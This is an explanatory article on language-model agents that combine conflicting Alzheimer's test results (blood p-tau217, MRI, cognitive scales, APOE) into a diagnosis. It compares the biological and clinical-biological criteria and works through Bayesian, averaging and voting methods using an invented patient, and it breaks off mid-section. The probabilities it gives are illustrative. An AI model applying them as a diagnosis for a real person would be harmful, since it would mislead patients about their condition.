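# Reliability of language-model agents that combine conflicting diagnostic results into a clinical diagnosis

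## What does the agent do, and why do its tools disagree?

Some clinical AI systems use a language model to read the results of several diagnostic tests and write one diagnosis from them. Developers have built several of these systems for Alzheimer's disease, because doctors who suspect it use evidence as varied as memory tests, blood and spinal-fluid measurements, brain scans and genes. The results often conflict, meaning that two or more of them, read separately, point to different diagnoses. The quality of the final diagnosis then depends on how the language model weighs the results against each other.

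In an invented case, a 72-year-old woman tells her doctor that her memory is getting worse. She scores 25 out of 30 on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), a short test of thinking on which 26 or above is usually considered normal. Her blood test is positive for p-tau217, a form of the protein tau that rises with Alzheimer’s disease. Her hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms new memories, has a normal volume on an MRI scan. She carries one copy of APOE ε4, a common gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer’s disease. The blood test suggests that she has Alzheimer’s disease, the scan is evidence against it, the MoCA score is borderline, and the gene variant is consistent with either diagnosis.

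### From the question to the report

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns from the large amount of writing it was trained on. An agent is a language model that can also run other programs, called tools, and read their output. Here, "tool" covers any program, test or model whose output the language model reads, including both the blood test and the software that measures the hippocampus. The aggregator is the language model that receives all these outputs and writes the diagnosis.

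*AD-CARE* (Hou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of the same name that handles a case in four steps. The doctor types in the patient's age, test scores, blood results and APOE status, and uploads the MRI file. A language model called the planner works out what the doctor is asking and which data are available, then plans which of the listed tools to run. For the 72-year-old, it could call programs that measure the hippocampus, the whole brain, the grey matter and the white matter, and another that forecasts her next scan. It would skip the genetic-risk calculator, which needs a file of raw genomic data that she does not have. In the third step, the tools run, and a second language model, the aggregator, checks that each run succeeded and that its output is plausible. If a check fails, the planner runs the tool again.

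In the last step, the aggregator reads everything alongside diagnostic guidelines and some example cases, then writes a report. The report gives one of three labels (normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease), a confidence level, the evidence for and against, and an explanation of how the aggregator resolved any conflict. Hou and colleagues write this step as R = C(O, Q, G, H), where R is the report, O the tool outputs, Q the doctor's query, G the guidelines and H the chat history. C is just the language model reading its input, and the equation doesn't specify how much weight to give a blood test relative to a scan. An earlier agent from the same group, *ADAgent* (2025), justified its diagnosis in a sample case by saying that most of its models supported it.

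The aggregator sometimes has to interpret results before it can check them for conflicts. For example, the hippocampus program typically returns volumes in millilitres, and the aggregator may then have to judge whether a given volume is normal for a woman of 72.

### What each test measures

Cognitive scales measure stage, which is how impaired the person is, whatever the cause. The Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) and the MoCA are both short tests with a maximum of 30 points, but the MoCA has harder items and detects milder impairment. The Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR) is based on an interview with the patient and someone who knows them well, and runs from 0 (no impairment) through 0.5 (very mild) to 3 (severe dementia). These scales can miss mild impairment. Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is a measurable decline that leaves daily independence largely intact. In ADNI, a long-running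 North American research cohort, clinicians had diagnosed MCI in 63 people who scored above 28 on the MMSE and zero on the detailed version of the CDR. *Diagnostic classifications based on cognitive, CSF, and PET biomarkers across ADNI cohorts* reports that 57.6% of those with an amyloid result were amyloid-positive.

Biomarkers measure pathology, the disease process in the brain. In Alzheimer's disease, a protein fragment called amyloid-beta clumps into plaques between nerve cells, and another protein, tau, forms tangles inside them. For an amyloid PET scan, clinicians inject a radioactive tracer that binds to the plaques. Radiologists can express the result on the Centiloid scale, where 0 is the average for healthy young adults and 100 is the average in mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease. *The Centiloid Scale in Amyloid PET Imaging* (Sotoudeh and Alizadeh, 2026) classifies scans below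 10 as negative, those above 30 as confidently positive, and those in between as uncertain. Tau PET uses a tracer that binds to tangles. Laboratories can also measure both proteins in spinal fluid collected by lumbar puncture.

Blood tests are the newest biomarker tests, and the leading one measures p-tau217. Although p-tau217 is a form of tau, its level in blood tracks amyloid closely. The review *Cutting through the noise* cites a study in which p-tau217 in blood detected amyloid about as well as p-tau217 in spinal fluid, scoring 0.91 and 0.94 respectively on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Roche's p-tau217 blood test for people aged 55 and over with signs or complaints of cognitive decline. Meglio (2026) explains in *FDA Clears Roche's Single-Biomarker Elecsys pTau217 Blood Test for Alzheimer Disease* that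 the result can be positive, negative or intermediate, and that an intermediate result calls for another test. The Alzheimer's Association (2026), a health charity, welcomed the clearance as the fourth for an Alzheimer's blood test but noted that no single test can diagnose the disease.

MRI volumes and FDG-PET measure damage to the brain. MRI shows where the brain has shrunk, and FDG-PET shows each region's glucose uptake, which falls where nerve cells are failing. Neither is specific to Alzheimer's disease, since other diseases and ordinary ageing also shrink the brain.

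A genetic test can estimate a person's risk of Alzheimer's disease, but it can't show whether the disease has begun, because a person's genes are the same before and after. Aarsland, Sunde and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of Alzheimer's disease pathology in the community*, tested 11,486 blood samples from a Norwegian population study. They found raised p-tau217 in 27.1% of people with no copy of APOE ε4, 46.4% of those with one copy and 64.6% of those with two. More than half of the people with the 72-year-old's genotype did not have a raised level. A polygenic score combines many variants into one estimate of risk by age, but it has the same limit.

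### Sensitivity and specificity

All of these tests make errors, and two numbers describe how many. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the test correctly flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. Hibar, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Elecsys pTau217 plasma immunoassay detection of amyloid pathology in clinical cohorts*, compared a prototype of the Roche test with amyloid PET in 538 people with cognitive impairment. They set a deliberately low cut-off of 0.189 picograms per millilitre (pg/mL). Their percentages correspond to these counts:

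| | Amyloid on PET | No amyloid on PET |
|---|---|---|
| p-tau217 at or above the cut-off | 390 | 102 |
| p-tau217 below the cut-off | 4 | 42 |
| Total | 394 | 144 |

Sensitivity is 99% (390 of 394) and specificity is 29% (42 of 144). A result below this cut-off is good evidence against amyloid, because the test missed only four people who had it. A result above the cut-off is much weaker evidence for amyloid, because most people without it also had results in that range. A higher cut-off would produce fewer false positives but miss more people with amyloid. Many p-tau217 tests therefore use two cut-offs and leave the results in between undecided. *Ruling in, ruling out* reports that about 20% of 499 people had results in between in the study behind the first such test that the FDA cleared.

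The chance that a patient with a positive result has the condition depends on the test's sensitivity and specificity, and on how common the condition is among people like her. In an example from the Alzheimer's Association's (2025) summary of its blood-test guideline, 30% of similar patients have amyloid, and a positive result from a test with 90% sensitivity and 75% specificity is right about 61% of the time. Aarsland and colleagues estimated a similar figure for p-tau217 in the general population, 59.9% at ages 70 to 74, rising to 92.6% at 90 and over. The 72-year-old went to a doctor about her memory, so her chance is probably higher than her age group's. Likelihood ratios, which compare how often a result occurs in people with and without the condition, allow this adjustment to be calculated exactly.

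### Four causes of conflict

The tests often conflict because they measure different things. Sotoudeh and Alizadeh report that amyloid builds up for 15 to 20 years before symptoms start, so a person can have a positive biomarker and normal cognitive scores for a long time. Aarsland and colleagues found raised p-tau217 in 23.5% of people aged 70 or over who had no cognitive impairment.

The mismatch is also common further along. *Evaluation of the revised criteria for biological and clinical staging* staged 838 amyloid-positive people in BioFINDER-2, a Swedish research cohort, by how far tau had spread in the brain and by how impaired they were. The two stages matched in only 37.7%, while 51.3% were more impaired than their tau would suggest and 11.0% were less impaired. In a companion paper with nearly the same title, *Evaluation of the Revised Criteria for Biological and Clinical Staging*,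 the stages matched in 56.1% of 380 ADNI participants. The ADNI participants who were more impaired than expected were three years older on average and had almost twice as much white-matter damage, which suggests that a second disease was adding to their symptoms.

In this kind of conflict, none of the results is wrong. The aggregator should report pathology and stage separately, and when impairment is worse than the pathology would explain, it should raise the possibility of a second disease. For the 72-year-old, it would report that Alzheimer's pathology is likely and that any impairment is slight. A single label makes it hard to report both. In the cases that Hou and colleagues used, the label "Alzheimer's disease" meant dementia due mainly to Alzheimer's, so a positive blood test could be correct without supporting that label.

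Chance measurement error is a separate problem. In *Short-interval variability and test-retest reliability of Alzheimer’s disease plasma biomarkers*, Beament, Wiltshire and colleagues (2026) took two blood samples from each of 92 people, usually within hours of each other and always within about three months. For p-tau217, 8% changed category between samples, though nobody moved between high and low. Two in three participants were healthy controls or symptom-free carriers of a rare Alzheimer’s mutation, so the rate in an ordinary memory clinic could well differ.

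The risk is concentrated near the cut-offs. *Analytical and clinical validation of the Lumipulse G plasma p‐tau217 assay* reports that when 37 samples were run a second time, one changed category because its reading fell from 0.23 to 0.20 pg/mL, crossing the cut-off of 0.22. The upper cut-off in that study was 0.34. Beament and colleagues found that one person's results on the same assay typically vary by about 11%, so someone whose true level was 0.36 would test below 0.34 roughly three times in ten. They also used different cut-offs, with "high" starting at 0.422, so a reading of 0.38 is high in the first study and indeterminate in theirs, even without measurement error. An aggregator that receives only the word "positive" cannot detect any of this. The remedy for chance error is to repeat the test or order a more precise one, and to treat a result near the cut-off as undecided until then.

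Results can also conflict because they come from different dates. Dittrich, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of high‐risk plasma p‐tau217 levels*, measured p-tau217 in 771 people in Gothenburg at about age 70 and again five to seven years later. Of those who started low, 89% stayed low and 4% moved to high. Of the 28 who started at an intermediate level, half moved to high. An old intermediate result is therefore much less reliable than an old low one, which usually still holds.

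Treatment can change test results faster. Sotoudeh and Alizadeh describe a trial of donanemab, a drug that removes amyloid, in which one group's average amyloid level fell from 107 to about 20 Centiloids in 76 weeks. Scans from before and after treatment would conflict even though both were correct. Handling such conflicts means ordering the results by date, checking for treatment between them and repeating any outdated tests. Hou and colleagues required an MRI within three months of the recorded diagnosis but used other kinds of data as available, without stating a time limit.

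A tool may also be faulty or unsuited to the patient. *Blood-based biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis*, a position paper from Italian medical societies, reports that poor kidney function can raise p-tau217 in people without amyloid, as can amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the motor nerves. It is less clear how much this matters. Aarsland and colleagues also saw higher p-tau217 in people with markedly reduced kidney function, but they cite earlier work in which kidney function only marginally affected the test's performance.

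Software has a similar problem. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease*, review a program that predicted MMSE scores from brain scans. It explained 90% of the variation in scores in the cohort its developers used to build it, but 25% in another cohort.

When a tool is biased for a particular patient, repeating the test does not help, because it will give the same wrong answer. AD-CARE's re-runs can help when a program crashes or returns an absurd number, but a plausible wrong number would pass the check. The aggregator has to discount the tool for that patient and request a different kind of test, such as a spinal fluid test or PET scan instead of a blood test.

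The 72-year-old's results, as her doctor first listed them, fit all four explanations. Her positive blood test could reflect early disease that has not yet affected her memory much, a reading just over the cut-off, a change since an older MRI, or failing kidneys. The p-tau217 concentration, the dates of the tests and a routine kidney test would narrow this down considerably, but the aggregator can use them only if its input includes them.

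## What do clinical criteria say when results conflict?

Two groups of specialists published criteria for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease in 2024, and they disagree about what the disease is. The Alzheimer's Association's workgroup considers an abnormal biomarker enough for a diagnosis. The International Working Group (IWG), a panel of dementia researchers and doctors, also requires symptoms. The two sets of criteria would usually give the same answer for a patient with clear memory loss and positive biomarkers, but they might differ for the 72-year-old, who has a positive blood test and a borderline MoCA score.

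### The biological definition

*Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* (Jack, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) gives the Association's version. It treats Alzheimer's disease as a process in the brain that starts years before symptoms, and it sorts biomarkers by when they become abnormal. Core 1 biomarkers, which change first, include amyloid PET, certain protein ratios in spinal fluid and the most accurate blood tests, chiefly those for p-tau217. One abnormal result on a sufficiently accurate Core 1 test establishes the diagnosis. Core 2 biomarkers, mainly tau PET, change later and track symptoms more closely. A normal tau scan can't rule the disease out, because a person in the early years may have plaques but too little tau for the scan to detect.

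These criteria allow a diagnosis of Alzheimer's based on an amyloid test, although the disease involves both plaques and tangles. Jack and colleagues defend this with autopsy records. Among 4,637 people who had symptoms and at least moderate plaques, 95% also had tangles widespread enough for a pathologist to diagnose Alzheimer's. Among 252 people with similar plaques but no symptoms, 74% had tangles that widespread, and in a smaller Arizona collection the figure was 87%. So a positive amyloid test is weaker evidence of the full disease in someone who has no symptoms.

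After the diagnosis, clinicians assign a biological stage and a separate clinical stage. The biological stage runs from A to D. At stage A, amyloid is present without visible tau. At stage B, tau appears in the medial temporal lobe, the region around the hippocampus. Stages C and D mean moderate and high levels of tau in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. The clinical stage runs from 1 (no symptoms) to 6 (severe dementia). At stage 2, a person has noticed a decline but still scores in the normal range on cognitive tests. At stage 3, which roughly corresponds to MCI, scores are abnormal but the person remains independent.

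A doctor writes the two stages together, as in "3B". Jack and colleagues expect patients to advance roughly together on both scales but allow for exceptions. A positive biomarker with near-normal cognitive scores is an ordinary combination, such as 2A.

### The International Working Group's objection

Dubois, Villain and colleagues (2024) replied for the IWG in *Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct*. They diagnose Alzheimer's disease only in people with both positive biomarkers and objective cognitive deficits in a recognised pattern. The typical pattern is a memory disorder in which the person fails to store new information. Other patterns mainly affect language, vision or behaviour. They call people with normal cognition and a positive amyloid or p-tau217 test "at risk". They reserve "presymptomatic Alzheimer disease" for unimpaired people who are almost certain to progress,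 such as carriers of certain rare mutations or people with both amyloid and neocortical tau on PET.

Their main argument is about prognosis. They cite an estimate that a 65-year-old man with a positive amyloid biomarker has a 21.9% lifetime risk of Alzheimer's dementia, 1.7 times the risk of a man without one. In another study they cite, 17% of cognitively unimpaired people with abnormal amyloid alone developed mild cognitive impairment within six years. If those figures are right, many people who never develop dementia would be diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease under the biological definition.

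Jack and colleagues compare people who have Alzheimer's pathology but no symptoms to patients with a slow-growing cancer that a test finds before it causes symptoms. In their view, the cancer is still a disease even if the patient dies of a heart attack first. They also point to Down syndrome, in which nearly everyone has Alzheimer's pathology by their mid-forties, an age when few die of other causes. One study put the lifetime risk of dementia for people with Down syndrome at 95%. Dubois and colleagues accept the cancer comparison for Down syndrome and for the rare mutations that cause Alzheimer's, but not for ordinary late-life Alzheimer's, because its course is much less predictable.

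Jack and colleagues also examined 34 people who had positive amyloid scans while unimpaired and were later autopsied. Of these, 32 had the full pathology. But the study selected only people who went on to develop MCI or dementia, so it doesn't show how many unimpaired people with positive scans never develop either.

The two sides mostly agree on the facts. Jack and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of unimpaired people. Compared with those who had neither amyloid nor tau, people with amyloid alone progressed to dementia at 1.5 times the rate, those who also had tau in the medial temporal lobe at 5.6 times the rate, and those with amyloid and neocortical tau at about 40 times the rate. *Disentangling risk of progression and clinical trajectories in preclinical AD* (Villain, 2025) sets out a similar gradient for the IWG, from a 5–31% risk of progression with amyloid alone to near-certainty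 with neocortical tau as well. On the other side, *Alzheimer's Disease Begins Years Before Symptoms* (Sperling, 2026) accepts that some people with abnormal biomarkers will never become impaired, but keeps the biological definition because treatment may work best before much nerve damage occurs.

The remaining disagreement is about whether "Alzheimer's disease" should refer to the underlying process or to the illness it may cause. The choice affects what doctors tell patients and what drug companies have to prove. Jack and Frisoni (2026), in *Alzheimer's Association Workgroup*, come from opposite sides but agree that the differences are not "just semantics" and call for a single definition. There isn't one yet. The Alzheimer's Association still presents the 2024 version as its criteria on its *Criteria for Diagnosis and Staging of Alzheimer's Disease* page.

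Both groups advise doctors not to use these biomarkers to diagnose people without cognitive impairment. If doctors tested only patients they had already found to be impaired, the dispute would rarely matter in a clinic. But an agent has to work with whatever results already exist, which may include a blood test that a healthy person bought online. Dubois and colleagues specifically warn about these purchases.

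### Two answers for one patient

If the 72-year-old's blood test is accurate enough to count as a Core 1 biomarker, the next step depends on a fuller assessment of her memory and thinking, because her MoCA score is borderline.

| | Fuller testing finds impairment | Fuller testing finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Biological definition | Alzheimer's disease, clinical stage 3 | Alzheimer's disease, clinical stage 2 |
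| Clinical-biological definition | Alzheimer's disease, if the pattern of deficits fits | At risk for Alzheimer's disease |

The cognitive result changes only her stage under the biological definition, but it determines whether she has the disease under the IWG's definition. She is independent in daily life, so she does not have dementia under either.

The IWG's answer also depends on which points she lost. If she lost all five on recalling words after a delay, that would suggest the typical memory disorder, although she would need a fuller memory test to confirm it. If she lost them on drawing and attention, her doctor would have to consider another form of Alzheimer's or another cause. An aggregator that receives only the total can't distinguish these cases. Dubois and colleagues based the diagnosis on spinal fluid or PET and expected p-tau217 blood tests to join them after approval. The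 FDA has since cleared such tests, but a cautious reader of the 2024 text might still want a scan or a lumbar puncture.

*From clinical judgment to biology*, a clinician's opinion piece, favours the IWG's position as more prudent for practice. The safer course for an agent is to report that Alzheimer's pathology is likely and that impairment is unconfirmed, and to state which definition it used for any label. AD-CARE's three labels make this harder because "Alzheimer's disease" in its test cases meant dementia, which is narrower than either definition.

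### What scans, scales and genes can add

Under the biological definition, the normal hippocampus doesn't count for or against Alzheimer's disease, because hippocampal shrinkage isn't specific to Alzheimer's. Jack and colleagues also leave MRI and FDG-PET out of biological staging, because the damage these scans show doesn't appear at a consistent point in the disease. Amyloid usually appears first, followed by tau, then nerve damage and symptoms. A normal hippocampus in someone with slight symptoms fits the early part of that sequence.

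Dubois and colleagues don't require an abnormal MRI or FDG-PET for their diagnosis either, but scans still help to find other diseases. For example, MRI can show strokes, and comparing the amount of brain shrinkage with the amount of tau can suggest another disease. Jack and colleagues describe an 89-year-old man with slowly worsening memory who had been diagnosed with probable Alzheimer's several years earlier. His amyloid scan was positive and his hippocampus had shrunk severely, but his tau scan was unremarkable. Nerve damage closely follows tau in Alzheimer's disease, so he had too little tau to explain the shrinkage. Jack and colleagues concluded that he probably had early-stage Alzheimer's plus LATE, a common disease of old age that also damages the hippocampus and has no specific biomarker.

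An agent that went with the majority of its tools, as ADAgent did in its sample case, would probably have correctly diagnosed Alzheimer's disease but missed the other disease, which was probably causing much of the man's memory loss. The one result that disagreed was the most useful for identifying that other disease.

Jack and colleagues use cognitive scales to help set the clinical stage after a biomarker has established the diagnosis, whereas Dubois and colleagues use them to help establish the diagnosis itself. Neither group sets a MoCA or MMSE cutoff for impairment. Jack and colleagues ask whether performance is in the abnormal range and whether it has declined from the person's own baseline. A retired professor, for example, could have declined considerably and still score 27.

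APOE ε4 indicates only risk, so it can't establish the diagnosis under either definition. Jack and colleagues exclude it from staging, but they assign carriers of rare mutations that cause Alzheimer's to clinical stage 0 even before any biomarker is abnormal. Dubois and colleagues use APOE to refine estimates of future risk. They count it towards presymptomatic disease only in the unusual case where a person has two copies of ε4 and loss of function in another gene, SORL1.

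European guidelines advise against routine APOE testing for diagnosis. Arican, van der Horst and colleagues (2025), in *What do European clinical guidelines say about genetic testing*, found this advice in England's national dementia guideline of 2018 and in European neurologists' guidance from 2010. A 2023 report by Britain's Royal College of Psychiatrists extends the advice to polygenic scores. They advise against testing because the result rarely settles a diagnosis, as the Norwegian blood survey showed. Once a doctor has a good biomarker result, the gene adds little information about whether amyloid is present. The guidelines do support testing for rare causal mutations when dementia starts unusually early or runs strongly in a family.

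APOE status will appear in many records because it matters for treatment. Antibody drugs that remove amyloid can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain, and the risk is much higher in people with two copies of APOE ε4. Jack and colleagues note that the FDA label for one such drug, lecanemab, recommends APOE testing before treatment. An agent may find a result that a doctor ordered for safety and mistake it for diagnostic evidence. AD-CARE's aggregator can receive both APOE status and a polygenic score, so it needs clear instructions about what they can't prove.

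### How accurate a blood test has to be

Neither set of criteria is a step-by-step guide to testing. The Alzheimer's Association issued one for blood tests in July 2025. The panel behind the *Alzheimer's Association Clinical Practice Guideline on the use of blood-based biomarkers* (2025) set two standards, both for patients with objective cognitive impairment in specialist care:

| Use of the blood test | Minimum sensitivity | Minimum specificity | What follows a positive result |
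|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 90% | 75% | Amyloid PET or a spinal fluid test |
| Replacing PET or spinal fluid | 90% | 90% | Pathology counts as highly probable |

A negative result makes Alzheimer's pathology unlikely in both cases. The panel warned that many commercial tests meet neither standard, especially when the laboratory uses a single cut-off. Used alone, the prototype Roche test's low cut-off would fail even the triage standard because its specificity is 29%.

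Jack and colleagues require a diagnostic blood test to be at least 90% accurate overall in the kind of patients who will take it. A test that only just meets the triage standard, with 90% sensitivity and 75% specificity, can't reach that in any population. If the 72-year-old took such a test, her positive result would be a reason to order a scan or lumbar puncture, but neither definition would support a diagnosis yet. The word "positive" in an aggregator's input doesn't show which kind of test produced it.

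Before ordering any test, the doctor also has to estimate the chance that the patient has Alzheimer's pathology. According to the Alzheimer's Association's summary of the guideline, a positive triage result becomes increasingly unreliable when that chance is below 30%, and the doctor should stop unless knowing the patient's amyloid status would still be useful. According to the summary, doctors should also be cautious with patients who have conditions or take medicines that may interfere with the test, and with those who have an obvious temporary cause for their symptoms.

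The panel rated the certainty of its evidence as low and made both recommendations conditional, meaning they won't suit every patient. It did not assess tests with two cut-offs or cover patients seen only in primary care. But the FDA-cleared Roche test can return an intermediate result, and the Alzheimer's Association reports that the clearance covers both primary care and specialist clinics. An agent used by a family doctor could therefore receive a legitimate result that the guideline doesn't cover.

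### How often biomarkers disagree

Even good biomarker tests give conflicting results fairly often. According to Jack and colleagues, one approved spinal fluid test was positive in 88% of people whose amyloid PET scans radiologists read as positive, and negative in 93% of those whose scans they read as negative. For another approved test, the figures were 85% and 94%. If half of a clinic's patients had positive scans, either test would conflict with the scan in about one patient in ten.

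Blood tests vary more. *Early Alzheimer's diagnosis*, a 2026 paper on primary care, puts their sensitivity and specificity for detecting amyloid at 80% to 97%, which corresponds to disagreement in 3% to 20% of patients. In the Roche prototype study, blood and PET disagreed in about 20% of people at the low cut-off, nearly always because only the blood test was positive. These figures come from test accuracy studies, which count disagreements but don't necessarily follow patients to find out which result was right.

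Some conflicts have known explanations. Spinal fluid measurements of amyloid may become abnormal slightly before PET does, and the scans can't reliably detect sparse plaques. A positive spinal fluid test with a negative scan may therefore mean that the scan missed an early case. Some blood tests also have little room for error, because the ratio of two forms of amyloid-beta differs by about 50% in spinal fluid between people with and without amyloid pathology, but by only 10–15% in blood. A small measurement error can move a blood result across the cut-off, which is one reason p-tau217 has proved more dependable.

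Besides kidney disease, Jack and colleagues list some medicines, head injury and cardiac arrest as possible causes of misleading results. The last two may raise p-tau only temporarily, so a later blood test could resolve the conflict. *Alzheimer's Disease in the Era of Geroscience* adds age, body composition and sample handling. Dubois and colleagues point out that researchers set many cut-offs in white North American and European groups, and that these cut-offs don't always transfer well to other populations.

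A positive tau scan with a negative amyloid scan is rare. Jack and colleagues don't count this combination as Alzheimer's disease, and attribute many such cases to values close to a cut-off. They also warn that the underlying disease can continue after a drug has cleared the amyloid, so the aggregator shouldn't withdraw an earlier diagnosis because of a negative amyloid scan after treatment.

### When biomarkers don't fit the symptoms

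When an older patient's symptoms are worse than the biomarkers would predict, the most common reason is probably mixed pathology. Jack and colleagues describe Alzheimer's disease on its own as the exception at advanced ages. Vascular damage, Lewy body disease and LATE often accompany it. In their example, a patient has positive Core 1 biomarkers but also visual hallucinations and the stiffness and slowness of Parkinson's disease. The biomarkers confirm Alzheimer's pathology, but the symptoms suggest Lewy body disease. An abnormal tau PET scan would make Alzheimer's more likely to be a main cause of the symptoms, and a normal scan would make it less likely. Clinicians can also check for Lewy body disease directly by testing spinal fluid for alpha-synuclein, the protein that accumulates in that disease.

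Cognitive reserve produces the opposite mismatch. Some people, often those with more education, tolerate a lot of pathology before their thinking suffers, so their normal scores and abnormal scans are both accurate. If the aggregator averaged the two into a verdict of "mild disease", it would understate the pathology and overstate the impairment.

An agent that relies on memory loss and a small hippocampus to diagnose Alzheimer's disease can miss atypical forms. In these forms, tau may spread through the neocortex while largely sparing the hippocampus, and the first symptom may be trouble finding words or interpreting what one sees. The 72-year-old's normal hippocampus would fit an atypical form, but her main complaint is memory, so early typical disease is a simpler explanation.

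### What the criteria leave to judgement

An agent that follows either set of criteria still has to make several decisions that the criteria leave to doctors. Jack and colleagues don't specify test brands or numerical cut-offs for staging. They treat accurate blood tests as equal to PET and spinal fluid tests for diagnosis, so the agent has no fixed ranking to use when two of them disagree. If a biomarker contradicts a strong clinical impression, they recommend further testing, but they don't say which test should come next or what to conclude if the patient can't have it. The Association planned a 2026 guideline on using the staging criteria in clinics, according to the medical news site Consultant360.

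Jack and colleagues state that nobody can know with certainty during life how much of a patient's impairment comes from Alzheimer's, partly because diseases such as LATE have no specific test. Doctors can only estimate it from the biomarkers and the pattern of symptoms. An agent goes beyond the criteria if it attributes all of an 85-year-old's memory loss to Alzheimer's because her amyloid scan is positive.

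Jack and colleagues also expect confounding conditions to be "apparent to the clinician". A doctor who notices a recent head injury can postpone the blood test. An agent may see the result weeks later with no mention of the injury, and it could not tell from the number alone that the injury may have affected it.

Even the 30% threshold for blood testing depends on what the Association calls a subjective estimate. Two agents could both follow the guideline and reach different decisions about the 72-year-old. One might put the chance of Alzheimer's pathology at 25% and advise against a triage test, while the other puts it at 40% and orders one.

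## How should conflicting results be combined in principle?

The 72-year-old has a positive blood test and a normal hippocampus, and her doctor wants to know how likely she is to have amyloid in her brain. The doctor can calculate this with Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, if he or she can estimate how common amyloid is among similar patients, how much a positive blood test raises the chance, and how much a normal hippocampus lowers it. Other ways of combining results either approximate this calculation or work without some of its inputs.

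### The calculation for one patient

Write D for "she has amyloid" and E for a test result. P(D | E) means the probability of D given that E has happened. Bayes' rule states that

P(D | E) = P(E | D) × P(D) / P(E)

The same formula holds for "not D", the possibility that she has no amyloid. Dividing the first version by the second cancels P(E), which is usually the hardest term to estimate:

P(D | E) / P(not D | E) = [P(D) / P(not D)] × [P(E | D) / P(E | not D)]

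The left side is the odds of amyloid after the test. The right side is the odds before the test, called the prior odds, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so a probability of 40% gives odds of 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. For a positive result, the likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the share of people without amyloid who test positive.

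Suppose that 40% of patients like her have amyloid. This prior is illustrative, but two research samples with average ages in the early seventies make it plausible. In *The Bio‐Hermes Study*, 21% of people with normal cognition, 35% of those with MCI and 60% of those with mild Alzheimer's disease had amyloid. In *Associating Cognition With Amyloid Status Using Partially Ordered Set Analysis*, 40% of 445 ADNI participants with either normal cognition or early MCI had amyloid.

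Suppose also that her blood test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the minimum that the Alzheimer's Association's panel set for replacing a PET scan. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, so it raises her odds from 0.67 to 6, which is a probability of 86%.

Suppose that 40% of patients with amyloid have a normal hippocampal volume on the scan, compared with 75% of patients without amyloid. The likelihood ratio of a normal volume is then 0.40 / 0.75, or 0.53. Her odds of amyloid fall from 6 to 3.2, and her probability falls to 76%.

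Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 similar patients, 400 have amyloid; 360 of them test positive, and 144 of those have a normal hippocampus. Of the 600 without amyloid, 60 test positive, and 45 of those have a normal hippocampus. So 189 patients have her combination of results, and 144 of them (76%) have amyloid.

The figure of 0.53 is also illustrative. *The utility of age-specific cut-offs for visual rating of medial temporal atrophy* measured how well hippocampal volume separated people with normal cognition from people with memory-related MCI. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, hippocampal volume scored 0.76 in people aged 75 or under and 0.65 in older people. If the volumes in each group follow bell curves of equal width and the cut-off lies midway between them, the likelihood ratios for a normal volume are about 0.44 and 0.64. But the study compared people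 by their symptoms, and hippocampal volume may separate people less well by amyloid, which would put the ratio closer to 1 and her probability closer to 86%.

The 2024 criteria don't use the hippocampus to define the disease, but it can still be weak evidence about whether amyloid is present (0.53, compared with 9).

### How much the inputs matter

*Translating blood-based biomarkers into Alzheimer's disease clinical practice* points out that the same positive blood test can support very different conclusions in memory clinics and in primary care. If 10% of similar patients have amyloid, the prior odds are 1 to 9. A positive result with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises the odds to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%.

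The cut-off matters as much as the prior. At the low cut-off in the Roche prototype study, 99% of people with amyloid and 71% of people without it tested positive, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4.

| Prior | Likelihood ratio of the positive blood test | After the blood test | After the normal hippocampus as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9 | 86% | 76% |
| 40% | 1.4 | 48% | 33% |
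| 10% | 9 | 50% | 35% |

In the first two rows, the aggregator might receive the same word, "positive", although amyloid is likely in one and unlikely in the other.

Language models don't reliably do this calculation. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families and found that larger and more capable ones updated their probabilities more consistently with the theorem. But it measured consistency as a correlation, so a model that made every update half as large as it should be could still get a perfect score. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models still generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in their input. An aggregator can use code for the multiplication, but it still needs a source for the prior and the likelihood ratios.

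### Averaging and voting

A simpler method is to calculate a probability from each test separately and average them. Starting from the 40% prior, the blood test alone gives 86% and the normal hippocampus alone gives 26%. The average is 56%, 20 points below the answer from Bayes' rule.

Averaging goes wrong because it gives the weak test as much influence as the strong one. Suppose the doctor added an uninformative test, whose results were equally common in people with and without amyloid. That test alone would leave the probability at the prior of 40%, but averaging this with the blood test's 86% would give 63%. Averaging also understates agreement. Two independent positive tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, should raise a 40% prior to 98%, but averaging their separate probabilities gives only 86%.

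A vote on the 72-year-old's two results is tied. Adding a genetic-risk calculator might break the tie in favour of amyloid, while adding three more MRI measurements instead could produce a four-to-one majority against it. The outcome depends heavily on which tools the developer happened to install. Simple voting works best when the tools are about equally accurate and make unrelated errors, but diagnostic tests for Alzheimer's disease meet neither condition.

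A vote works if each result gets the right weight. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. The prior contributes −0.41, the positive blood test +2.20 and the normal hippocampus on the scan −0.63. The total of 1.16 converts back to a probability of 76%. The blood test counts about three and a half times as much as the scan.

### Tests that make the same errors

The calculation so far assumes that the blood test and the scan are conditionally independent. This means that among people with amyloid, knowing one result doesn't help predict the other, and the same is true among people without it. If the results are conditionally dependent, multiplying their likelihood ratios counts some of the evidence twice.

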